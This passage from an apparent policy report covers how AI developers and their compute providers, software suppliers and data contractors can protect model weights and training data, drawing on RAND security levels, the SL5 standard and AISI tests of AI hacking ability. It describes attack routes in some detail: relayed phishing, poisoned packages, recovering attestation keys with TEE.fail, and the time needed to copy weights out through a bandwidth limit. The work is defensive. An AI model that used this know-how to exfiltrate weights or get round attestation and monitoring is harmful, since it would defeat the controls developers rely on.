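All of this is informed opinion, not measurement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes, and the published scores are rounded central estimates of their views. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers. Their answers varied far more on physical entry, human intelligence and supply chain attacks. They differed especially over attacks that read signals leaking from a machine, and over whether an attacker could draw on a large stock of unreported software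 flaws.

In the full table of scores in RAND's report, only 10 of the 38 routes score above 1 for amateurs. Eight of those 10 involve passwords, updates, permissions, settings or stray copies of data, which baselines usually cover. For the most capable states, 20 of the 38 routes score 5.

The table also separates suppliers that hold information from suppliers whose products the victim uses. For crime syndicates, stealing through a vendor with access to information scores 2, while attacking through the victim's equipment, services or code scores 4. The lower score fits the fact that few vendors hold weights. A similar table for the theft of grading instructions would probably rank data contractors higher.

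### What RAND asks for at each level

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table picks out the measures that differ most.

| Level | Protection of the weights | People and testing | Outside standard named | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption where practical; a log of access | Basic training; internal reviews | The lowest stage of a US government model for access control | Not specified |
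| SL2 | Copies only on servers; a log of every sensitive action; hardware security keys for sensitive access | Reviews by outsiders; rewards for people who report flaws | NIST's framework for secure software development | Not specified |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated machines; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | An insider threat programme; an elite outside team that attacks the firm as a real intruder would | SP 800-171, and later CMMC Level 3 | 2 |
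| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing | Occasional integrity tests of staff; repeated attempts by the firm to steal its own weights | FedRAMP High | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | A constant search for flaws that nobody has reported | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

SP 800-171 is one of many entries at SL3, and FedRAMP High is one entry at SL4. A supplier with CMMC Level 2 status has therefore met part of SL3 but may lack the rest, including the copy-resistant software and the outside attack team. Cyber Essentials is closest to SL1, although SL1 also includes a log of who opened the weights.

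RAND extended the scale in 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels "weight security levels" and added a parallel set of "insight security levels" for training methods, with 44 routes of attack. Their experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The ratings differ from those of 2024 partly because training methods, unlike weights, can leak in a casual conversation, and perhaps partly because the newer study converted yes-or-no judgements into a five-point scale.

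Other work since 2024 has focused on the top level, SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns that level into a set of controls, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models, with links that let data travel in only one direction.

### Six thefts compared

The scores below are RAND's, for the closest matching route. The last two columns compare a short baseline, Cyber Essentials, with a long one, SP 800-171. RAND did not score these schemes, so those columns are based on a reading of their rules.

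| Theft | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Cyber Essentials | SP 800-171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phished password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Stops simple versions, slows others | The same, and logs may reveal the intruder |
| Unpatched server | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Stops it once the fix is in | Stops it if the firm's own deadline is short |
| Poisoned software package | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Mostly misses it | Slows it |
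| Bribed employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | Misses it | Slows it |
| Tampered hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Misses it | Mostly misses it |
| State operation with physical access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Misses it | Delays it at best |

A thief might phish for a password by emailing a project manager at a data contractor a link to a copy of the firm's login page. If she types in her password, multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only that password. A better-prepared thief also collects her one-time code, passes both to the real site within seconds and logs in as her. This helps explain why social engineering, the wider category of tricking people, scores 3 even for amateurs against a firm that already uses multi-factor authentication.

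A hardware security key defeats the relay because it responds only to the genuine site's address. RAND asks for such keys at SL2 for sensitive access, but Cyber Essentials also accepts one-time codes. If the thief gets in, the damage depends on what the manager's account can open, so a firm that limits her to her own project loses only that client's instructions.

A fixed patching deadline works well against attacks on unpatched servers. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries about two months after Microsoft had released a fix, so a firm that met a 14-day rule on supported machines would have been safe. SP 800-171 asks only for "timely" correction and lets each firm choose the number of days.

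Update deadlines don't help against a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Finding and using one scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for states. Update deadlines also don't protect a server missing from the firm's list of machines. RAND treats such gaps in the list as the main concern at SL2.

**A poisoned software package.** An attacker inserts code into a new release of a popular library, and a programmer at a software supplier installs it. The code sends out every credential it finds. A sound password and an up-to-date laptop don't prevent this. Malware protection tends to recognise code that someone has already reported, so it often misses an attack on its first day. Automatic updates can make things worse, because a firm that installs every release immediately gets the poisoned one before anyone has reported it.

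Limited permissions help more, because malicious code can steal little from a build machine that holds no long-lasting credentials. SP 800-171 also requires firms to control which programs may run and to monitor traffic leaving the network, which gives them a chance of noticing the attack. At SL3, RAND adds a software inventory, so that a firm can quickly find which machines installed the bad release. At SL4, it adds proof of how each piece of software was built.

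**A bribed employee.** An employee who sells a client's files uses a valid account on a healthy laptop, so the five Cyber Essentials controls hinder the theft only by limiting what the account can reach. SP 800-171 requires firms to screen staff, divide sensitive duties between people and keep logs. But screening happens mostly before the bribe, and logs deter a thief only if someone reads them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design, so even a company with a strong reputation for security can lose files this way.

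To protect model weights, RAND recommends reducing the number of people with access, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and letting staff run a model without being able to copy it. Some experts said weights could not be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A data contractor cannot fully apply these measures, since annotators have to read the grading instructions to follow them.

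**Tampered hardware.** RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Such a cable can pose as a keyboard, so a ban on memory sticks does not block it. Someone could also alter a server at the factory or in transit, before the compute provider's controls apply. SP 800-171 makes planting a device harder by limiting visitors and removable media, but it says little about equipment that arrives already altered. RAND asks for careful sourcing and sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3, and audits of the hardware's code at SL4.

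**A state operation with physical access.** Locks, guards and visitor logs stop an ordinary burglar, and disk encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key. But a state can get its own person hired as a technician, reach equipment at another site or capture signals that leak from the machines. Evading physical access controls scores 1 for crime syndicates and 5 for top-priority state operations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an operation, and argues for a government programme to build one.

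The supplier's country matters too. RAND's scores mostly assume that the attacker is a foreign intelligence service working in secret. RAND expects defence to be much harder where a government has a history of using state power against organisations on its own soil. A developer should ask where a supplier's offices and machines are. A certificate may list these locations in its scope, but it won't cover the risk they carry.

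### The arithmetic of many suppliers

A developer with many suppliers faces a risk that no single certificate reveals. If supplier i has a probability p_i of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the probability of at least one breach among n suppliers is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together". Each term 1 − p_i is the chance that supplier i gets through the year safely, so the product is the chance that all of them do.

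If 50 suppliers each have an independent 1% risk of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. If a baseline cuts each supplier's risk to 0.2%, that chance falls to 1 − 0.998^50, or 9.5%. These inputs are illustrative, and a real baseline may achieve a smaller cut, but they show why a developer might care about a risk that looks trivial to each supplier.

Now suppose attackers also have one route that the baseline does not cover, such as bribery at a key contractor, with a 10% chance of success. The total becomes 1 − (0.998^50 × 0.9), or 18.6%. Without the baseline it would be 45.5%, so the baseline still removes more than half of the risk. But even a perfect baseline could not bring the total below 10%, and the developer would gain more from closing that one route than from tightening the checklist for all 50 firms. A single supplier that falsely claims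 to meet the baseline could have a similar effect on the total.

Suppliers that share software do not fail independently. Suppose all 50 use the same file-transfer program, and the only danger is a flaw in it that has a 1% chance each year of exposing every firm at once. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then 1%, compared with 39.5% if the suppliers failed independently. The average is half a breach per year in both cases, but with shared software all 50 breaches happen together. In one week, the developer would lose everything its suppliers held and have no unaffected firm to switch to. When each supplier has a 1% risk, the chance of at least one breach can be anywhere from 1%, if all the suppliers fail together, to 50%, if no two ever fail in the same year.

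A baseline that pushes every firm towards the same approved tool could reduce the number of small breaches but make the largest one bigger. This is a reason to record which products suppliers have in common.

The formula also treats each p_i as fixed, although thieves may change targets in response to defences. An opportunist who finds one supplier well protected will often rob an unrelated firm instead, which is good for the developer. A thief who wants this developer's assets will try its next supplier, so a stronger defence at one supplier raises the risk at another.

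Suppose such a thief has three routes with chances of success of 60%, 40% and 30%, and can make only one attempt before the developer notices. Closing the best route lowers the thief's chance from 60% to 40%. If the thief can try all three unnoticed, and the attempts are independent, closing the best route lowers the chance from 83% to 58%. Early detection that limits the thief to one attempt lowers the chance from 83% to 60% while all three routes are open, and from 58% to 40% once the best one is closed.

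### Whether baselines matter for model weights

States are among those with the most to gain from stealing weights, and they have many routes. An update policy and two-factor authentication leave most of the 20 top-scoring routes open. Thieves will accept more expensive methods when the weights are more valuable, and RAND points out that one more operation often adds little cost for a state, which has already paid to develop its tools. A checklist can also do harm. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework may draw attention away from a firm's particular needs. A small supplier's only security engineer may spend weeks gathering screenshots for an assessor.

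On this view, a developer should focus on the few suppliers that can reach the weights, and should demand far more from them than any common certificate does. The other suppliers would matter mainly because of what their software and accounts can do inside the developer's systems.

Even capable attackers use easy methods when those work. Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies, relied on targeted phishing. A baseline forces such attackers to use scarcer or riskier methods. Using a zero-day, for example, may expose it and make it useless for later operations.

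Blocking easy attacks also frees defenders' time, since a security team that deals with a stolen password every week is less able to investigate a strange transfer of data at night. The people RAND interviewed disagreed about which measures matter most, but many independently stressed well-built foundations that let a security team control and monitor its systems. RAND generally advises firms to bring one security level's controls to maturity before investing in the next, and to start early only on measures that take years.

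The reply is persuasive about the order of work, but a baseline is still not enough. RAND says that strength against one category of attack cannot compensate for a gap in another, so even perfect password rules at a compute provider do nothing about an altered server. A developer should therefore ask a compute provider about more than its baseline certificate. At a data contractor that never sees the weights, criminals and competitors make up more of the likely thieves, and a baseline covers a larger share of what they would try, apart from using insiders.

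Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were themselves finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was her personal impression, and it is now more than a year old. If it was right, many developers still had ordinary controls of their own to finish.

### What AI-assisted attackers change

RAND's scores date from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific routes as liable to change very quickly. AI models have become better at hacking since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two later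 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

AISI has also tested models on whole attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulation that no model had solved. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be chance, but the success on the second simulation is harder to attribute to chance.

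The tests were easier than a real theft in important ways. AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access, and the simulated companies had no active defenders or security monitoring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes from the April results that the model cannot reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. But many of a developer's suppliers are small firms, and UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports AISI's conclusion that the model may already be able to attack small, weakly defended firms once it has a way in.

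RAND sorts attackers partly by skill and time, and AI models may now supply some of both. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports AISI's finding that Mythos Preview carried out attacks that would take human professionals days. An amateur with such a model, its safeguards removed or evaded, may match or outperform a professional opportunist on the digital routes. Even before these models, Thiergart noted that someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. The amateur's score of 1 for zero-days therefore looks out of date. AI helps much less with bribing a technician or entering a building.

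RAND's scores are for a single operation, but AI also reduces the effort each attempt takes, so attackers can make many. If one automated attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is 64%, by the same formula as for suppliers. An attacker who once had the resources to study only the compute provider can now try every firm on the list, including the ten-person one.

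A baseline for suppliers therefore has to withstand better attackers than it was designed for. The easiest routes are still the right ones to close first, since an automated attacker also needs a way in. But a 14-day deadline for installing updates now gives attackers more opportunity than it did, because a model that can find flaws may also help them turn a newly published fix into an attack within that period. Monitoring also matters more, but Cyber Essentials does not require it, so a certified supplier can lack monitoring just as AISI's simulated companies did, which made them easier to attack.

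## Standards written for AI data centres, software and data

Several groups have begun to write security standards for AI data centres, because general certificates contain little about the machines that hold model weights. Four documents matter most for compute providers: the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an SL3 standard from RAND, NIST's draft SP 800-239, and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on advanced AI. As of December 2026, no outside body appeared to certify firms against any of them. Software suppliers can provide signatures and build records, which a developer can check itself. Data contractors have no dedicated standard, so a developer has to assemble suitable controls from other sources.

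### What general standards miss in an AI data centre

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares existing standards. These include NIST's SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and frameworks for cybersecurity and AI risk, as well as ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The paper applies them to a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models, and looks for places where their assumptions fail. It concludes that many of the controls still apply, but that the standards were not written with AI training in mind.

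The gap in monitoring arises because security teams usually watch the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre, while most of a training run's traffic stays inside. The run spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. Ordinary inspection tools may not cope with that volume, and they cannot be installed on the links between the chips. A provider could therefore monitor its outside connections well enough to pass an audit and still see almost nothing of what happens between its AI chips. Responding to an alarm is also harder, because stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

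FAI also found that the standards do not sufficiently cover checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model saved so that training can restart after a failure. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so operators need these copies. But each checkpoint is also a portable version of the model. A developer that asks a provider only about the finished weights may overlook stored checkpoints of a nearly finished model.

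Administrators control the servers through a separate management network. Each server contains a small computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely. The controller works independently of the operating system and can change the low-level software that starts the machine. Malicious code at that level can survive reinstalling the operating system. FAI warns that a break-in on the management network can spread across the whole cluster, and recommends giving that network the highest protection.

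The gaps in physical security and signal leakage matter mainly for defending against states. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals, called emanations, from which a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data. FAI found that, outside classified settings, current data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against this. It adds that power and cooling systems also become more important targets when the attacker is a state.

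FAI compared documents and did not test any buildings, so a particular provider may do much more than its certificates require. It also considered a data centre with a single owner and user, which leaves out the shared clouds that many developers rent. Guo and Tomlinson do consider sharing, and warn, for example, that if a chip's memory isn't properly cleared after a job, the next customer may be able to read what remains.

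In the meantime, FAI advises starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a supplement that adapts existing controls to a particular setting. The SL5 standard takes the same approach.

### What the SL5 standard adds

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with contributions from government specialists, data centre operators and security staff at AI developers. Its 43 controls fall into 10 families and build on NIST's SP 800-53. For each control, the standard reprints NIST's text and then adds guidance or fills in some of the blanks that NIST leaves to the organisation. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip designs. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within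 six months of deciding to.

The design centres on "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. These enclaves sit inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave. Researchers can still try out new code quickly, but only on machines in the larger network without direct access to the weights.

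The hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabit per second. The connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes each. A thief who used all of it would need about 93 days to copy the weights. At 100 megabits per second, the theft would take only 22 hours. The standard lets each organisation set the limit, and the task force lists the right value as an open question.

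Unlike most controls in this field, this one works even if nobody notices the theft. It depends on the weights being much larger than the answers the model has to send out. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size could steal them in a quarter of the time. The operator can widen the size difference somewhat by sending less, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

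The limit conflicts with the way some companies train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can work on one model almost in real time. Under the SL5 standard, each enclave must stay within one building, and any larger transfer between enclaves must go on encrypted disks. The task force acknowledges that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and has asked for ideas.

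The physical rules draw on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Protected areas can have no wireless devices, and can have windows only where a safety code requires them. Racks that process the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens escaping signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. Only people in the highest of five vetting levels may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. A compute provider that rents space in another firm's building would have to escort the landlord's technicians continuously, which is much stricter than any general certificate requires.

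The task force doubts that private vetting is good enough for SL5. A company cannot search government intelligence files, and the standard lists privacy laws in California and Illinois as a possible obstacle to monitoring staff. Adequate screening may require government help, such as classified contracts or new legal powers.

Some of the controls apply to the provider's own suppliers. The provider must keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, pass its security requirements down to relevant subcontractors, and look into firms up to four or five steps away in the supply chain. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, it must test a sample to confirm, for instance, that the chips reject unsigned software. Each link between sites needs two encryption devices in series, from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

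Nobody can yet obtain an independent SL5 certificate. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and leaves out most of the controls that SL5 would need. A company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves each facility, and the task force lists whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance as an open question. A provider that claims to meet the SL5 standard is therefore offering a self-assessment against part of a future standard. The standard's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but state that this does not imply endorsement of everything in it.

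A data centre's prospects of reaching SL5 depend on what it has to do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not be reached before AI systems automate AI research. RAND is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models, and concludes that firms could build secure ones today with proven technology. But those designs depend on fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry, which would rule out most research and training.

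### The NIST draft and the unpublished standards

A US government plan for AI calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. As part of its response, NIST published a draft of SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, then describes the threats to each kind of system and some possible solutions. It contains no list of requirements that an assessor could mark as met or failed.

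The draft covers only the computing environment, so a compute provider could follow all of its suggestions and still have weak physical security. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, although they do describe threats from suppliers and insiders.

The draft is more useful on how to verify security. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while the models, data and software in an AI data centre change constantly. They recommend automatic, real-time logging wherever someone handles the data, and building continuous compliance checks into the data centre from the start. This suggests that a developer should ask its compute provider for a live record of who has read the developer's checkpoints, as well as last year's audit report.

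The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects the guidance to matter even though it is voluntary for private firms, because earlier NIST documents, including SP 800-53, became requirements in federal contracts. The firm has some interest in the prediction, since it helps clients write comments on NIST drafts, but the precedents are real. Any such requirement would have to wait for a more specific document.

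Far less is public about the other two documents. The agenda for an online workshop in July (NIST, 2026) lists talks called "RAND SL3 Standard", by Jair Aguirre of RAND, and "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", by Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI. No public text of either document is known, so it's unclear what they require or how close they are to being finished. The workshop's web page, *Securing AI Data Center* (NIST, 2026), describes the event as part of NIST's effort to develop standards and a chance to hear what government, industry and academia need.

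| Document | What it contains | Status in December 2026 | Can a firm get an outside certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard, SL5 Task Force | 43 controls that take years to prepare | Preliminary draft, version 0.1, first published in March 2026 | No; a company approves its own facilities |
| SL3 standard, RAND | Not publicly known | Subject of a talk in July 2026; no public text known | No known scheme |
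| SP 800-239, NIST | Threats and possible solutions for the computing environment | Draft of July 2026; comments closed in September; no final version known | No; it lists no requirements to certify |
| Data centre framework, CAISI | Not publicly known | Subject of a talk in July 2026; no public text known | No known scheme |

For most suppliers, the SL3 standard would be the most useful of the four. It addresses crime syndicates and insiders, who are realistic threats to a cloud firm or a data contractor, and few suppliers could afford an SL5 building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also recommends developing a data centre standard in phases, starting with current best practice.

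Someone also has to issue the certificates. In a study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues outlined several ways to check developers, including government enforcement for high-risk models, government authorisation for federal use and an industry consortium that certifies firms. The consortium might be the easiest to extend, because its members could require the same certificate from all their suppliers.

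Until then, operators have to adapt general frameworks. The workshop agenda lists a talk from the University of Bristol on using an NCSC assessment framework for its AI supercomputer. A developer can do something similar by contract, choosing a few controls from the SL5 standard, such as a limit on outgoing data or escorts for technicians, and paying an outside assessor to check them at the data centre it uses. Because the SL5 standard builds on SP 800-53, an assessor who already does FedRAMP work would recognise its structure. The resulting audit report would cover only those controls and would not show that the provider has reached SL5.

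### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a developer check what software a rented machine is running before sending it anything secret. The SL5 standard requires it for AI chips in weight enclaves. Combined with confidential computing, it works in five steps:

1. The maker of the chip puts a secret key into each one during manufacture, for example in tiny fuses. The machine's other software cannot read this key. The maker also vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
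2. When the machine starts, the hardware measures each piece of important software before running it. A measurement is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
3. The developer sends the machine a new random number. The hardware combines this number with the measurements in a statement and signs it.
4. The developer's own server checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it has just sent, and that the measurements match a list of approved software. The random number stops a thief from replaying an old statement.
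5. If everything matches, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open. If anything fails, the provider is left with an encrypted file.

Suppose an administrator at a compute provider has 10,000 servers and secretly installs software on one of them to copy weights. An auditor who samples 25 servers has a 0.25% chance of choosing that one, and no chance if the audit took place the month before the installation. Attestation checks each server every time it requests the key. If the measurements include the altered software, they will not match the list and the server will not receive the key. Attestation can therefore prevent a theft that a yearly audit might discover only afterwards.

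The developer also does not have to trust the provider's statements or an assessor the provider pays. This may be one reason the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities, three places above better auditing protocols. However, the technology still has serious gaps.

A matching measurement shows that the software is the approved version, but not that it is safe, because an approved program with a flaw still produces the expected measurement. If an intruder exploits the flaw after the machine has started, the measurement taken at startup does not change. The SL5 standard requires continuous checks and a log that reveals tampering, but repeating the startup measurement more often does not solve this problem. The developer still has to update its software and remove old versions from the approved list.

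An attacker may also misuse approved operations. For example, one operation might move data within the chip and another might send results out. Each is harmless alone, but a hostile machine could run them in an order that leaks the weights. The task force found no current commercial defence against this. It suggests either having the chip check the order of operations or combining them into larger blocks that experts verify as a whole. It is uncertain whether either approach would work for the many different tasks in AI research.

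Physical access is the most serious problem for a developer that rents machines. The SL5 standard notes that the commercial threat models for confidential computing exclude physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement that passes the developer's check, and then receive the key that decrypts the weights.

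A technician with a key to the cage would have the access this attack requires, so a developer that uses remote attestation still needs evidence of the building's locks, escorts and inspections. Attestation protects best against a remote intruder, or an administrator who can control the software but cannot touch the machine.

The SL5 standard also requires AI chips to control their own isolation, encrypt the links between them and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. According to the standard, Nvidia's Blackwell chips instead rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a weakness in that processor can affect the AI chip. Chip makers have to include the required features before they finalise a design, and suitable chips may not arrive in time. Even if they do, the developer would depend on the maker, because someone who altered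 a chip at the factory could bypass all of these protections.

### Signatures and build records for software

A general security certificate covers a software supplier's offices and accounts better than the code the supplier ships. Signatures and build records apply to the code itself and mainly reveal tampering. A developer's systems can check them automatically at every update, without waiting for an auditor.

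A signature on a package shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact file. If an attacker later changes the file on a download server, the signature no longer matches. But the signature cannot show whether the code was already malicious before the key holder signed it. The corrupted SolarWinds update had a valid signature because the intruders added their code before the company signed the update.

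A build service turns programmers' source code into the package that customers install. Build provenance is a record of that process that identifies the source code, the build service and the instructions it followed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework that grades these records. At its first build level, a record exists but may be easy to forge. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build instructions that programmers write.

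A thief could steal the password that a supplier uses to publish a gateway library like LiteLLM, which has itself been breached. The thief could then build a malicious version on a laptop and upload it under the project's name. The download site would accept it because the password is correct. A developer that requires a record from the project's usual build service would reject the package, because the thief cannot produce that record from a laptop. The same check could have caught the false torchtriton package if the victims' systems had been configured with the real package's origin.

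Provenance does not prevent an attack if the thief can change the project's source code. The build service will build the malicious version and record it accurately. The record will help investigators find the change later, but only a careful review could have stopped it. If the thief controls the build service, the record may be false. An independent team can sometimes discover this by building the same source code elsewhere and comparing the results.

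Model signing applies the same idea to a trained model, which may consist of many large files. The publisher computes a fingerprint of every file, lists the fingerprints and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then detect a changed, missing or substituted file. This matters because developers and their suppliers often start from models that others have published. Guo and Tomlinson describe how the criminal group NullBulge poisoned code repositories in 2024 on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

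A signature would not reveal that a publisher had trained a model on poisoned data, or that an attacker had published a harmful model under a new name. Model signing also does not prevent theft, because a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original and has the same valid signature.

| What the attacker does | Package signature | Build provenance | Model signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a package after its release | Detects it | Detects it | Does not apply |
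| Uploads a false package with a stolen publishing password | Detects it if the signing key is separate and safe | Detects it if the developer checks for the usual build service | Does not apply |
| Takes over the build service | Usually misses it | May miss it; an independent build can reveal it | Does not apply |
| Gets malicious code into the source | Misses it | Misses it, but records which version of the source was used | Does not apply |
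| Swaps the files of a published model | Does not apply | Does not apply unless the model has a build record | Detects it |
| Trains a hidden flaw into a model before its release | Does not apply | Usually misses it | Misses it |
| Copies secret weights | No effect | No effect | No effect |

These checks work only if the developer's systems reject anything that fails them. The developer should therefore ask a software supplier which build service it uses, who can approve changes to the source code and where it keeps its signing keys, and then enter the answers as rules in its own installation tools. For a ten-person supplier, publishing a signed build record for each release may be easier than preparing for a long audit, and would give the developer more information about the product.

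### Controls for data contractors

There appears to be no published security standard specifically for firms that collect, label or grade AI training data. The international ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of such data, including labelling, but is not designed to prevent theft. The SL5 standard covers the data a contractor delivers, but only to protect the developer from it. It requires the developer to hold outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically for poisoned examples and other attacks, and have people review what the screening flags. The task force admits that even the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

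These rules don't protect files held by contractors, and one contractor, Mercor, has already been breached. Four measures from other fields fit this work well: minimal data, locked-down remote desktops, separation between customers and verified deletion.

Minimal data means sending the contractor only what its workers need, for only as long as they need it. If a project lasts 50 weeks and the developer sends equal weekly batches, deleting each one when the work on it is done, a thief who gets in on a single day finds about 2% of the material. If everything stays on the contractor's server, a thief who gets in near the end of the project finds nearly all of it. The developer can also remove model names, dates and internal notes that would reveal the project's purpose. However, graders who see only fragments may judge less consistently.

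The grading guide is harder to divide, because workers need it throughout the project. A developer can write shorter guides for separate tasks, so that a person who grades medical answers never receives the rules for computer code. Giving each group a slightly different guide can also help trace a leak, although workers who compare their copies may notice the differences.

A locked-down remote desktop keeps the files on a central machine and sends the worker only an image of the screen. The administrator turns off downloads, printing and copying to the worker's own computer. This suits a contractor with 2,000 freelancers that cannot inspect their personal laptops. If each freelancer sees 50 tasks a day, malicious software on one laptop can record those 50, but cannot collect the other freelancers' 99,950 unless the account can reach them.

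Remote desktops do not stop someone from photographing the screen or copying text by hand. Showing the worker's number on the screen may deter this, and limiting the number of tasks each account can open reduces the loss. Unusually fast browsing should trigger an alert. The central machine also becomes a more valuable target, so its administrators need stronger protection than the freelancers do. If the developer runs the remote desktops itself, the contractor's own systems do not need to hold the files, but the developer then has to manage thousands of outside accounts.

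Keeping customers' data separate limits what a thief can reach after breaking into a contractor that serves rival developers. Each customer's data should have its own storage, encryption keys and administrator accounts, because separate folders are not enough if one administrator's password opens all of them. A worker who moves from one project to another should lose access to the old one the same day. A penetration tester can check part of this by starting with an account on one customer's project and trying to reach another customer's files. The developer should also ask whether project managers work for several customers, because a manager can carry ideas between them without copying any files.

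Deletion is the hardest of the four to verify. A contractor can show that a folder is gone but cannot prove that no copy remains in a backup, an email or a freelancer's photographs. The developer should agree with the contractor at the start on a list of every place where the data may be stored, then require a deletion record for each one when the project ends. It should also ask how long the contractor keeps backups, since a deleted file may stay in a backup for another 90 days.

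Encryption makes deletion easier to verify. If the developer holds the only key and the contractor's systems request it for each session, the developer can destroy the key to end access to every encrypted copy, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere, so this works best with remote desktops that prevent saving.

A developer can put these measures in its contract without waiting for a new standard. It can also ask the contractor to include them in its next SOC 2 report, because SOC 2 lets a firm write its own controls. For example, the contractor could commit to deleting each batch within a week, and the auditor would test a sample of the deletions.

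## Measured effects of basic controls

Much of the public evidence on whether a basic checklist reduces attacks concerns Cyber Essentials, the British scheme with five technical controls. This evidence includes a study of known software flaws, a reconstruction of real breaches, insurance data, a government survey and one large company's experience with its partner firms. The controls probably stop many common attacks, but the evidence does not reliably show how many. None of these studies measured the theft of model weights or tested the controls against state attackers.

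### The Lancaster tests

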